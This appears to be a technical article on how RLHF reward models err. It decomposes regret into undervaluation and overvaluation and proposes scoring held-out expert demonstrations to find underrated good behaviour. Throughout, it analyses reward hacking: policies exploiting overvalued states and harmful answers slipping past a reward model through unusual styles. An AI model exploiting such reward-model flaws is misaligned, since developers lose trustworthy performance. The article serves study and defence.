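# Using expert demonstrations to check reward models where the ideal policy would go

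## Reward models, policies and the states they visit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn higher rewards. The rules of a board game supply the reward, but most useful work has no such rules. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort, traffic law and other things that are hard to measure.

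Designers therefore often learn the reward from human judgements. The learned function is a reward model, R-hat. It replaces the true reward, R, which is the score the designers care about but usually cannot observe. Developers used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn raw language models into chatbots.

The human judgements used to train a reward model mostly concern ordinary behaviour, because that is what people were shown. A much better agent would act differently and reach different situations, where nobody may have checked the reward model's scores. Recordings of skilled people at work are one way to check those scores.

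### States, actions and policies

A state is the situation at one moment, and an action is what the agent does in it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates both with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". The designers can change the policy but not how fast the room warms.

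Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Discounting also keeps the total finite when a task has no natural end. The expected reward of a policy π is then the average over all the runs it might produce:

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × average of [ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

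The factor (1 − γ) only sets the scale, so that a policy earning 1 at every step has J = 1. The ideal policy is the one with the highest J under the true reward.

### Expected reward as an average over visits

There is a second way to write the same quantity, and almost everything about checking reward models depends on it. Each time a run passes through state s and takes action a at step t, it adds γᵗ R(s, a) to the total. Instead of adding up the steps in order, one can gather all the contributions that come from the same state and action. What multiplies R(s, a) is then the discounted number of times the policy gets there:

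μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × average of [ sum of γᵗ over the steps t at which the run is in s and takes a ]

This is the policy's visit distribution, which papers call the occupancy measure. Its entries add up to 1, and expected reward becomes a plain weighted average:

J(π, R) = sum over all s and a of μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

In a thermostat example with γ = 0.9, the room starts cold, one step of heating brings it into the target band, and further heating keeps it there. If a policy switches the heater on at once, the room is cold only at step 0. The policy's visits are 0.1 cold and 0.9 warm, so J = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If a policy waits two steps before heating, the room is cold at steps 0, 1 and 2. Its cold visits come to 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271, and J falls to 0.729. The reward function is the same in both cases, so the difference in J comes entirely from how much each policy visits each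 state.

Because the formula is linear in the reward, the amount by which the reward model misjudges a policy is the model's error at each point, R-hat minus R, averaged over that policy's visits. A model can therefore be very wrong about some state and still predict a policy's reward perfectly, provided the policy never goes there. The same model will badly misjudge a policy that spends most of its time in that state.

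### Learning a reward from comparisons

People are poor at putting consistent numbers on behaviour. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that numerical ratings from humans tend to be badly calibrated and take more mental effort than choosing the better of two examples. So the usual training data are choices: a prompt, two answers, and a label for the one the person preferred. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, connects those numbers to the choices:

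probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual choice, so it is 0.05 if the model scores the preferred answer 3 points above the other and 3.05 if it scores it 3 points below.

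The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 2 and 1 fit the data exactly as well as 102 and 101. Adding a constant c to every score therefore doesn't change the fit. It also doesn't change which policy is best, because visits add up to 1 and so J rises by c for every policy.

The constant may also differ from prompt to prompt, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. A model could score every answer about cooking ten points above every answer about tax law, and no comparison between two answers to the same prompt would reveal it. The book therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

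Even the differences between scores need support from the data. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of people's preferences between answers, restates the classical condition for a fixed set of items. Comparisons determine the scores up to a constant only if the graph of comparisons is strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. Without such links, the difference between two scores depends on how the network generalises. So if nobody has compared an expert's answer, or anything much like it, with an ordinary one, the difference between their scores is not based on any human judgement.

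For behaviour that unfolds over many steps, people compare whole trajectories or fragments of them, and the formula uses each one's total discounted reward (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The claim that adding a constant changes nothing can then fail when the fragments differ in length. If the reward of every step rises by 1, ignoring discounting, a ten-step fragment gains 10 and a twenty-step fragment gains 20. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that comparisons between full, unending trajectories cannot detect a constant added to every step, but comparisons between fragments of every length can, and in principle they determine the reward of every possible transition. That last result relies on the strong assumptions that data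 is unlimited and that people's mistakes follow the formula precisely.

Skalse and colleagues also describe a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing how it ranks policies, called potential shaping. It assigns a number to each state, and at every step it adds the discounted number of the state entered to the reward and subtracts the number of the state just left. Over a whole run these terms cancel, except for one that depends only on the starting state, which no policy can influence. Two reward functions can therefore give different rewards in nearly every state and still rank all policies identically. This means a low score on one state is not by itself evidence of a mistake, and totals over trajectories are much better evidence.

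### Training a policy, and whose behaviour the model has seen

In policy training, the policy acts, R-hat scores the result, and an algorithm raises the probability of the actions that led to higher scores. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the policy strays too far from a reference policy, often the model before reinforcement learning.

In the basic procedure that Casper and colleagues describe, the reward model's training data are samples from the starting model, with human feedback attached. Designers can also produce as much of the trained policy's behaviour as they like by running that policy. They can't sample the ideal policy's behaviour, because nobody has the ideal policy and finding it is the purpose of training.

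People tend to discover a reward model's errors in the states that the trained policy visits. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model is typically inaccurate away from its training data, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go", and that the usual remedy is to collect new human labels as training proceeds. But they also note that features the model overrates become more common in the new data, while features it underrates disappear from it. The agent goes to overrated states it finds, where people can see the mistake, but it avoids underrated states, so no new labels about them arrive. Both kinds of error can add to regret, the gap in true reward between the ideal policy and the trained one.

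Casper and colleagues note that, because the true reward is unknown, developers generally test a reward model by training a policy on it and judging the results. This tests the reward model only in the states that policy visits, so it does not help much with checking the model in states an ideal policy would visit.

A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of an expert doing the task, such as a surgeon's movements, a programmer's session, or a written answer to a prompt. The expert was pursuing the real goal and never saw R-hat, so a low score from the model could not have steered the expert away from a good state. A competent expert should also pass through at least some of the states that an ideal agent would use. The data may already exist. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots, Lambert counts roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, in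 the stage before any reward model.

Using expert demonstrations in place of the ideal policy is natural but risky. Kaufmann and colleagues give some reasons for caution about demonstrations in general: good ones are not available for every task, methods that learn from them struggle to surpass the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Expert demonstrations are examples of good behaviour, and how close they come to ideal is an empirical question.

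### One answer or many steps

A chatbot that gives a single answer is the simplest case. A dataset supplies the prompt, the model writes an answer, R-hat scores it, and the episode is over. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. The visit distribution is then just

μ(prompt, answer) = share of that prompt in the dataset × probability of that answer given the prompt

The policy does not affect the first factor. Two policies given the same dataset can differ only in their answers, so comparing their visits is equivalent to comparing their answers. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this equivalence for a broad family of distance measures. It holds because the share of each prompt cancels in every ratio between the two policies' visits. For KL divergence, which belongs to this family, they show that the equivalence also holds when each token counts as a separate action, since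 only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text.

The hidden constants also cancel in the one-step case, as long as all policies answer the same prompts. If R-hat adds ten points to every cooking answer, every policy's score rises by the same amount. But if the expert is scored on cooking and the trained policy on tax law, only the expert gets the ten points.

None of this applies to agents that act repeatedly. When an agent searches the web, edits files or runs code, the states it reaches depend on its earlier actions and how the world responded to them. In 2024, Laidlaw and colleagues expected that the equivalence would soon fail for language models as developers began to train them over long conversations and with tools. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) documents that shift and contrasts the older one-step episodes with multi-step ones in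 which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

Over many steps, small differences in how two policies act add up to large differences in the states they visit. Suppose one coding agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of deleting something it cannot recover, and another has a 1% chance. The two look almost identical at any single step, but after a hundred steps, about 10% of the first agent's runs include such a deletion, compared with 63% of the second's. Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in a simulator of diabetes treatment, where a policy that tends to give only slightly less insulin than the original policy produces glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

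### Two measures of distance

Comparing bodies of behaviour requires a number for how far apart two distributions are. The two common choices are KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) and chi-squared divergence. For a distribution P measured against a reference Q:

KL(P, Q) = sum of P × log(P / Q)

chi-squared(P, Q) = sum of (P − Q)² / Q

Both are zero when P and Q are identical, and both are infinite if P gives any weight to something that Q rules out. They differ in how they treat things that Q makes rare. Suppose there are only two outcomes, A and B, and consider the chance of A, using natural logarithms:

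| Chance of A under Q | Chance of A under P | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.61 | 24.3 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 3.91 | 2,499 |

Between the last two rows, A becomes a hundred times rarer under the reference. KL a little more than doubles, while chi-squared grows about a hundredfold, because KL uses the logarithm of the ratio P / Q, whereas chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. Laidlaw and colleagues favour chi-squared for this reason: it more strongly penalises a policy for entering states that the reference almost never visits.

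Neither measure is symmetric. Swapping P and Q in the middle row, so that the reference does A half the time and the new policy does it only 1% of the time, lowers KL from 1.61 to 0.64 and chi-squared from 24.3 to 0.96. Both measures are much larger when a policy takes up a rare behaviour than when it gives up a common one. An ideal policy whose best moves are rare in the reference is therefore far from the reference by either measure, especially chi-squared.

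## How undervaluing the ideal policy's states costs performance

Nobody can compute regret directly, but some simple bookkeeping shows which of the reward model's errors add to it, and by how much.

### Splitting regret into three terms

Write π* for the ideal policy and π̂ for the trained policy, so that

regret = J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R)

Now subtract and add back the score that the reward model gives each policy, J(π*, R-hat) and J(π̂, R-hat). The total stays the same, and the pieces regroup as

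regret = undervaluation + overvaluation + optimisation term

undervaluation = J(π*, R) − J(π*, R-hat)

overvaluation = J(π̂, R-hat) − J(π̂, R)

optimisation term = J(π*, R-hat) − J(π̂, R-hat)

Expected reward is an average over the states and actions a policy visits. Undervaluation is therefore the average of R − R-hat over those the ideal policy visits, and overvaluation is the average of R-hat − R over those the trained policy visits. Errors on states and actions that neither policy visits do not affect the sum of the two.

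The optimisation term compares the ideal and trained policies by the reward model's scores. If training worked perfectly, no policy scores higher than the trained one, so the term is zero or negative and regret is at most undervaluation plus overvaluation. The trained policy can then lose 9 points only if those two errors add up to at least 9. If training stopped early, the term can be positive, and the reward model doesn't cause that part of the regret.

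The derivation doesn't assume that π* is the best policy, so it also holds if we replace π* with an expert, as we do later. It then splits the expert's true advantage over the trained policy.

### An example with three options

Suppose a task takes one step and offers three options. Option A is what the expert does, which in this example is also ideal. Option B is ordinary behaviour, and option C exploits a flaw in the reward model.

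| Option | True reward | Model score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (expert's) | 10 | 5 | 5 too low |
| B (ordinary) | 6 | 6 | none |
| C (exploit) | 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 too high |

The agent picks C, which has the highest score, and earns 1 when it could have earned 10. The regret of 9 is the sum of 5 points of undervaluation on A, 5.5 points of overvaluation on C, and an optimisation term of 5 − 6.5 = −1.5. The next table shows what happens when the scores change.

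| Scores of A, B, C | Agent picks | Undervaluation | Overvaluation | Optimisation term | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 6.5 (original) | C | 5 | 5.5 | −1.5 | 9 |
| 5, 6, 1 (only C corrected) | B | 5 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| 10, 6, 6.5 (only A corrected) | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 12 (A corrected, C scored 12) | C | 0 | 11 | −2 | 9 |

Correcting C's score stops the exploit but leaves a regret of 4, because the agent falls back on ordinary behaviour. Correcting A's score removes all the regret, even though C's score of 6.5 is still far too high, because A now scores higher than C. Any score above 6.5 for A would have the same effect. But this repair works only if no exploit outscores A. If the model had given C a score of 12, correcting A's score would not have reduced the regret.

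The split between undervaluation and overvaluation depends on the choice of anchor, meaning an option whose score everyone agrees to treat as correct. If we add 5 to every score, A, B and C get 10, 11 and 11.5. The agent still picks C and regret is still 9, but now A's score is right and C's is 10.5 too high. Comparisons can't distinguish the two sets of scores, so without an anchor only the sum of undervaluation and overvaluation is meaningful. The tables above use B as the anchor. Ordinary behaviour is a sensible choice because most of the training data is about it.

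When a task takes many steps, undervaluing one state can keep the agent from reaching any of the rewards that come after it. Take a coding agent with γ = 0.9. It can patch around a bug and earn 0.6 at every step, or it can run the full test suite in its first step, which earns 0, and then earn 1 at every later step. The true J is 0.6 for patching and 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for testing first. Suppose the reward model is right about everything except the test run, which makes up a tenth of the better policy's discounted visits and which the model scores at −4. Testing first then scores 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.5, below the 0.6 for patching, so the agent learns to patch. Regret is 0.3, the sum of 0.4 from undervaluation, 0 from overvaluation and −0.1 from the optimisation term.

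### Which errors come to light

Retraining on the agent's own behaviour exposes overrated options but not underrated ones. In the example, developers train the agent and see it choose C. People label C as bad, the reward model learns from the new labels, and C's score drops to 1. The agent then moves to B, and people check B's score and find it correct. The agent now earns exactly the reward that the model predicts, and every score that anyone has a reason to check is right, but regret is still 4.

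Even overvaluation comes to light only after the agent has acted on it, which is too late if the first exploit does irreversible damage.

Most work on repairing reward models during training addresses the visible errors. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited comparisons of the starting model's answers would not, in general, keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes, because the best fit to the old answers is not the best fit to the new ones. The paper's method needs no new labels. It retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, weighting each by the current policy's probability of producing its two answers divided by the starting model's. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter language model, three rounds of this method won 73.6% of comparisons against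 reference summaries, compared with 62.9% for standard training, as judged by a larger reward model standing in for humans.

The gain is large, but the weights depend on how likely the current policy is to give each answer. If the policy's chance of giving an A-like answer has dropped from 2% to 0.02%, the formula cuts the weight of any comparison between an A-like answer and one whose probability hasn't changed by a factor of a hundred. Ackermann and colleagues reduce this effect by flattening the weights heavily for stability in their language-model experiments. Even so, the method makes the reward model more accurate on the answers the policy is moving toward, which may not be the ones the ideal policy would give.

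One might hope that a policy would stumble on A by chance and learn from it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out how fast this could happen under policy gradient, the usual family of training algorithms. In the simplest version of their setting, with a single prompt and answers that share no features, an answer's log-weight in the policy grows at the rate

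probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

An answer that scores below average therefore loses probability each time it comes up. Shang and colleagues consider such errors usually harmless, because it rarely matters whether a bad answer scores 2 or 3. They make an exception for the answer with the highest true reward, which here is A.

The same formula shows why correcting a score may not be enough. Suppose the policy mostly gives B, so its average score is about 6, and gives A one time in a thousand and C one time in ten. With A's score corrected to 10, A's initial rate is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004, while C's is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so C, the exploit, grows more than ten times faster. Shang and colleagues prove that attraction to mediocre answers can stall training for an arbitrarily long time. They also prove that if two reward functions differ only on answers that are improbable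 enough at the start, training on either for a fixed period gives nearly the same policy. The claim that correcting only A brings regret to zero therefore assumes an optimiser that finds the best-scoring option wherever it is. In a real training run, the policy may also need to be made more likely to give A, for instance by first training it to imitate demonstrations. The proofs cover simple policies with exact gradients, so for large networks the numbers are only indicative.

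Once the policy produces excellent answers, errors in scoring them hurt performance badly. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the best policy under the usual KL penalty. This policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, a top answer gets a boost 148 times as large as a median one. In the paper's calculations, a reward model that ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly still brings the policy close to the best achievable win rate at moderate distances from the reference. If the model reverses the order of the best answers, results look acceptable while the policy stays close to the reference but collapse as it moves further away. The calculations assume that equally good answers always get equal scores, so they leave out exploits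 where one bad answer scores higher than others that are just as bad.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that the starting model rarely produces such top answers, so sampling from it is a very inefficient way to collect them. They took answers from stronger models instead. However, a reward model trained naively on those answers may learn their superficial features, such as a house style, rather than what makes them good.

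### The origin in offline reinforcement learning

The three-term split comes from offline reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy from recorded data without further trial and error. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) states it as Lemma 3.1 for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The errors in the lemma are in the estimated long-run value of each action, so they include mistakes about how the world responds as well as about reward. If only the reward is wrong, the lemma's formula reduces to the one above.

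Jin and colleagues call the overvaluation term "spurious correlation" and the undervaluation term "intrinsic uncertainty". They explain the names with a one-step problem in which every action has a true reward of 0 and the learner estimates each reward from a few noisy trials. Each estimate is right on average, but the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, which tends to be one whose noise was positive. With a hundred actions, one trial each and noise of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is about 2.5 too high on average. The ideal policy's action does not depend on the data, so the error in its estimate averages zero.

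A reward model can systematically score A too low, because labellers may share a blind spot or may never have been shown anything like A. Averaging does not remove this kind of error. Overvaluation would be the main worry if errors were pure noise, but systematic errors make undervaluation a concern too.

### Lower bounds

Jin and colleagues' remedy for overvaluation is pessimism, which means optimising a lower bound on the estimate instead of the estimate itself. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a review of the field, give the argument in its shortest form. Let L(x) be a number that is never above the true reward R(x), let x̂ be the option with the highest L, and let x* be any option to compare it with. Then

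R(x*) − R(x̂) ≤ R(x*) − L(x̂) ≤ R(x*) − L(x*)

The first inequality holds because L(x̂) is at most R(x̂), and the second because L(x̂) is at least L(x*). The resulting bound does not depend on overvaluation. In Jiang and Xie's words, "the guarantee only pays for how much we under-estimate the optimal policy". Jin and colleagues' full theorem has the same structure. If the estimates are within a known margin of the truth, and the learner subtracts that margin, regret is at most twice the margin, summed along the ideal policy's path. The factor of two arises because the estimate may already be one margin too low before the learner subtracts another. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can eliminate this remaining uncertainty about the ideal path.

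With the three options, suppose the model knows B's reward to within 0.5 and those of A and C only to within 6. All three true rewards fall within these margins. The lower bounds are −1 for A, 5.5 for B and 0.5 for C, so the agent picks B, and regret is 4. Pessimism leads to the same choice as correcting C's reward, but nobody has to find the exploit first. The guarantee relative to B is excellent, because the agent can be at most 0.5 worse than ordinary behaviour. The guarantee relative to A only limits the loss to 10 − (−1) = 11, which is useless because the true rewards span a range of 9.

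Pessimism causes this loss because it deliberately lowers the scores of everything unfamiliar, including rare excellent options as well as rare exploits. The guarantee improves only with better information about A. If new labels raise A's estimate to 9.5 with a margin of 1, its lower bound becomes 8.5, the agent picks A, and the guarantee falls to 1.5. Practical training methods approximate such lower bounds in various ways, and checking the scores on good behaviour addresses the error that remains in all of them.

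### Coverage

How large the undervaluation can be depends on how much data there is about the places the ideal policy visits. The standard measure is the coverage ratio (the literature also calls it the concentrability coefficient). If D(s, a) is the share of the training data that concerns state s and action a, then

C(π) = the largest value of μ(s, a) / D(s, a) over all s and a

where μ is the visit distribution of π. The ratio is 1 if the data has the same distribution as the policy's visits, and infinite if the policy goes anywhere that the data never does. It converts error on the training data into error on the policy's visits:

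average squared error on π's visits ≤ C(π) × average squared error on the training data

Suppose an expert spends 20% of the time in states that make up 0.5% of the training data, and the ratio of expert time to data share is no higher for any other states. Then C is 40. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data is 0.1, its average error over the states the expert visits is at most 0.1 × √40, or about 0.63. If the data share were 0.005% instead of 0.5%, C would be 4,000 and the bound would rise to about 6.3.

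Jiang and Xie derive a similar bound on the error in estimating a policy's total reward from n recorded steps. Up to a constant factor, it is

V / (1 − γ) × √( C(π) × log(N / δ) / n )

Here V is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of candidate value functions the learner chooses from, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The proof requires a set of candidates that is rich enough in a particular technical sense. Since C and n appear as a ratio, a policy with forty times worse coverage needs forty times as much data for the same guarantee.

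Coverage is much easier to achieve when it is measured by visits than by whole trajectories. Jiang and Xie describe a world with one state and two actions, where the data comes from random choices and the policy of interest always chooses the same action. The visit ratio is 2, however long the task. Over twenty steps, the chance that every random choice matches the policy's is 1 in 2²⁰, so the ratio is about a million for a method that needs matching trajectories.

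A learner that maximises its estimates needs good coverage of the ideal policy, to keep undervaluation small, and of the trained policy, to keep overvaluation small. Because the trained policy isn't known in advance, the theory requires coverage of every policy that training might produce. In a branching world with two choices at each of twenty steps, no dataset can provide this, because some path always has a ratio of at least a million. With pessimism, the data only needs to cover the one policy used for comparison. However, C depends on where that policy goes, which is usually unknown, though one can try to estimate it from samples of an expert's behaviour.

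The ratio is also a worst case, because it doesn't account for generalization from one state to another. If scores depend on a limited set of features, the data only has to cover the features that matter. Jiang and Xie note that error can then stay bounded even where the raw ratio is infinite.

### When fitting the comparisons isn't enough

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied these ideas to reward models trained on human choices. Their Theorem 3.9 describes a case with four options in which the ordinary way of fitting a reward model fails at every sample size above one, while a pessimistic version succeeds. (One step of the printed proof assumes more than 500 comparisons.)

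Each option's true reward is the sum of the features it has. Feature 1 is worth −1 and feature 2 is worth 0.1.

| Option | Features | True reward | Typical fitted score after an unlucky choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 and 2 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a2 | 1 | −1 | 1.36 |
| a3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The data consists of n − 1 comparisons between a1 and a2, plus a single comparison between a2 and a3. The n − 1 comparisons give an accurate estimate of feature 2's value, but only the single comparison gives any information about feature 1. In that comparison, the person choosing prefers the worse option, a2, with a probability of about 27% under the Bradley–Terry formula. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives feature 1 the highest value the parameter limits allow, which produces the scores in the last column when n is large. The agent then picks a1 and loses one point compared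 with a4. Expected regret stays above 0.1 however large n gets, because the additional comparisons are all between a1 and a2.

The pessimistic version subtracts a margin from each score, and the margin is larger when the data determines the score less well. It is large for a1 and a2, whose scores depend on one comparison, and small for a4. Regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Nobody compared a4 with anything, but its advantage over a3 is well established because that advantage comes entirely from feature 2. So the reward model can still judge an ideal answer correctly when that answer is missing from the data, provided the data determines the features that make it good.

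Zhu and colleagues' general bound (Theorem 3.2) is the product of an estimation error that shrinks as n grows and a coverage factor, which is larger when the comparisons less precisely determine the difference between the ideal answer and a chosen reference point. The reference point serves as the anchor, and without a suitable one the factor can be arbitrarily large even when the data determines every difference that matters. They suggest using the most common kind of answer in the data as the reference point. They also prove that when coverage is poor, any method's worst-case performance loss is at least a constant multiple of the coverage factor divided by √n.

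With a3 as the anchor, a4's score in the table is exactly right, so the whole failure is overvaluation of a1. If the anchor is instead a1, which appears in many comparisons, all scores drop by 2.36 and the same failure becomes undervaluation of a4. A test that scores expert answers relative to ordinary ones would detect the failure but would not show which of the two scores was wrong.

### Low average error with high regret

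Developers commonly judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons of the same kind as its training data. A 2026 statistical review, also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a model can be accurate on average over such comparisons while optimisation concentrates on the places where it greatly overestimates the reward. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) formalised this concern in theorems in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

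They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on it leads to a policy with regret below L. Both numbers are fractions of the possible range, so an L of 0.1 means losing at most 10% of the difference between the best and the worst policy. Proposition 3.2, which Lukas Fluri sets out in his own summary of the paper, gives a sufficient condition. In terms of this J, it is

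ε < (range of J / range of R) × (smallest share of any state and action in the data) × L / √2

Any data that includes every situation becomes safe once the average error is small enough, but in practice the rarest situation's share makes that limit too strict to be useful. If that share is a millionth, L is 0.1 and the two ranges are equal, the average error has to be below 0.00000007 of the range. Chatbots have far more than a million possible answers, so their limit would be even lower. The paper shows that the condition is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof couldn't relax it by more than that.

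Proposition 3.3 covers the opposite case, showing that the data is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and all the states and actions it visits together make up less than ε of the data. The proof builds a reward model that gives those rare states the highest possible scores and is correct everywhere else. The model's average error is tiny, but the bad policy is optimal under it.

In the three-option example, if C makes up one in a thousand training examples and the model scores A and B perfectly but gives C a 12, the average error is 11 / 1,000 = 0.011 points and regret is 9, the largest possible. If A instead makes up one in a thousand examples and the model undervalues it at 5 but scores B and C correctly, the average error is 0.005 points and regret is 4. Both mistakes are very hard to detect from the average error on ordinary data.

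The two mistakes differ in how much checking they require. There may be only a few good ways to handle a request, some of which an expert can demonstrate, but there are usually very many bad ways. Fluri's summary gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can come in any language or style, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space, and some of these styles will be almost absent from the training data. If 100 bad policies visit separate parts of the space, their shares of the data total at most 100%, so at least one has a share of 1% or less. The paper's Corollary 3.4 states that no data distribution is safe when there are at least 1/ε such policies. Adding expert demonstrations doesn't make the emoji answers any less rare, so a reward model can score every demonstration correctly and still lead the agent to one of those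 answers.

The paper proves a similar result for training with a KL penalty, provided that for every prompt the reference policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability. All these results describe the worst case, since a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case, as it does elsewhere, and leaves open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

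## Scoring expert trajectories with the reward model, step by step

A low average error on ordinary data can hide a reward model's worst mistakes about good behaviour. Recordings of an expert allow a more direct check:

1. Set aside demonstrations that played no part in training the reward model.
2. From the same starting points, collect the trained policy's behaviour, ordinary behaviour like that in the reward model's training data, and deliberately bad behaviour.
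3. Score all four with the reward model and compare the trained policy's score with the expert's.
4. Where the trained policy scores higher, find the steps at which the expert loses score.
5. Show a judge both ways of continuing from those steps and ask which is better.

The score gap, the anchor argument and the reading of the outcomes are derived here from the regret formula and are not published results. The method for finding the steps applies a standard identity. Other parts have counterparts in studies with different aims. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) put demonstrations into a reward model's comparison data. The closest published example of steps 1 and 3 is in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026). In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) scored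 experts' edits to a text one at a time, which is similar to step 4.

### What a positive score gap means

The score gap is the trained policy's average score under the reward model minus the expert's:

score gap = J(π̂, R-hat) − J(expert, R-hat)

In the three-option example, the agent picks C, which the model scores at 6.5, and the expert picks A, which the model scores at 5. The gap is 1.5.

If the reward model were right and the expert were ideal, no policy could score higher than the expert. A positive gap, where the trained policy does score higher, therefore means that the model is wrong, the expert is not ideal, or both. We can't tell which from the recording, because it contains the expert's actions but not their true value. Even a perfect reward model produces a positive gap if the trained policy is better at the task than the expert.

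With the expert in place of the ideal policy, the regret formula rearranges to

undervaluation + overvaluation = score gap + expert's true advantage

In the example, 5 + 5.5 = 1.5 + 9. If the expert is at least as good as the trained policy, the combined error is at least as large as the gap and may be much larger.

The gap is most useful after developers have fixed an exploit. Once they correct C's score and the agent settles on B, the gap is still 6 − 5 = 1. The developers can therefore use the expert's recording to find a problem they would miss by labelling more of the agent's behaviour.

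### Using ordinary behaviour as an anchor

If the expert is ideal, the gap of 1.5 shows that the reward model is wrong, but not how much of the error is in its score for A and how much is in its score for C. To separate the two, we need a reference point, and we can again use B, the ordinary behaviour.

The model scores A 1 point below B and C 0.5 points above B. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C, the model has both orderings wrong. It then, relative to B, undervalues A by at least 1 point and overvalues C by at least 0.5 points.

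The full errors also depend on how much better each option is. The true margins are 4 points between A and B and 5 between B and C, so the errors are 4 + 1 = 5 and 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. A panel of judges can supply the margins. If a share p of them prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a margin of log(p / (1 − p)), so a margin of 4 corresponds to 98% agreement. The margin of 9 between A and C would produce about one dissent in 8,000 judgements, so it is much easier to measure in two parts, from A to B and from B to C. Using these margins requires the reward model's scores to be on the formula's original scale. Many reward models' scores are not. Ibarz and colleagues, for instance, rescaled theirs during training to a standard deviation of 0.05.

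The anchor must be typical of the reward model's training data, which may not be what people would call ordinary. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models for a simulated running robot on comparisons of clips from an agent that was learning at the same time. When that agent practiced more between rounds of labelling, most of the clips showed good running. New agents trained from scratch on the resulting reward did worse, probably because the training clips included too little bad running. Clumsy movement would have been a poor anchor for that reward model because it was rare in the training data.

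In a second experiment, the agent mostly stayed in one of two rooms, so the data barely constrained the reward in the other room, and single networks sometimes wrongly predicted high reward there. An easy way to test an anchor is therefore to train several reward models on the same data from different random starts. If their scores are similar for ordinary behaviour but the gap between the expert's score and the anchor's varies from model to model, the data does not determine the expert's score.

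### Collecting the behaviour and computing the gap

Holding out a demonstration means holding out its prompt or task as well. Wiliński and colleagues fit a reward on 80% of their prompts and held out the other 20%. Demonstrations can also leak in through the reward model's starting weights. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, started their reward models from a language model already fine-tuned on their demonstration dataset. That is sensible for training, but it would make those demonstrations unsuitable for checking the reward model.

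All four kinds of behaviour need the same starting points because a reward model can add a different constant to each prompt's scores. For ordinary behaviour, developers can run the model that produced the original training data on the held-out prompts. Bad behaviour might be answers to the wrong question, steps in the wrong order, or known exploits. It is included because a reward model that gives everything the same score would otherwise pass, with a gap of zero with any expert. If the bad behaviour scores about as high as the expert's, a small gap is uninformative.

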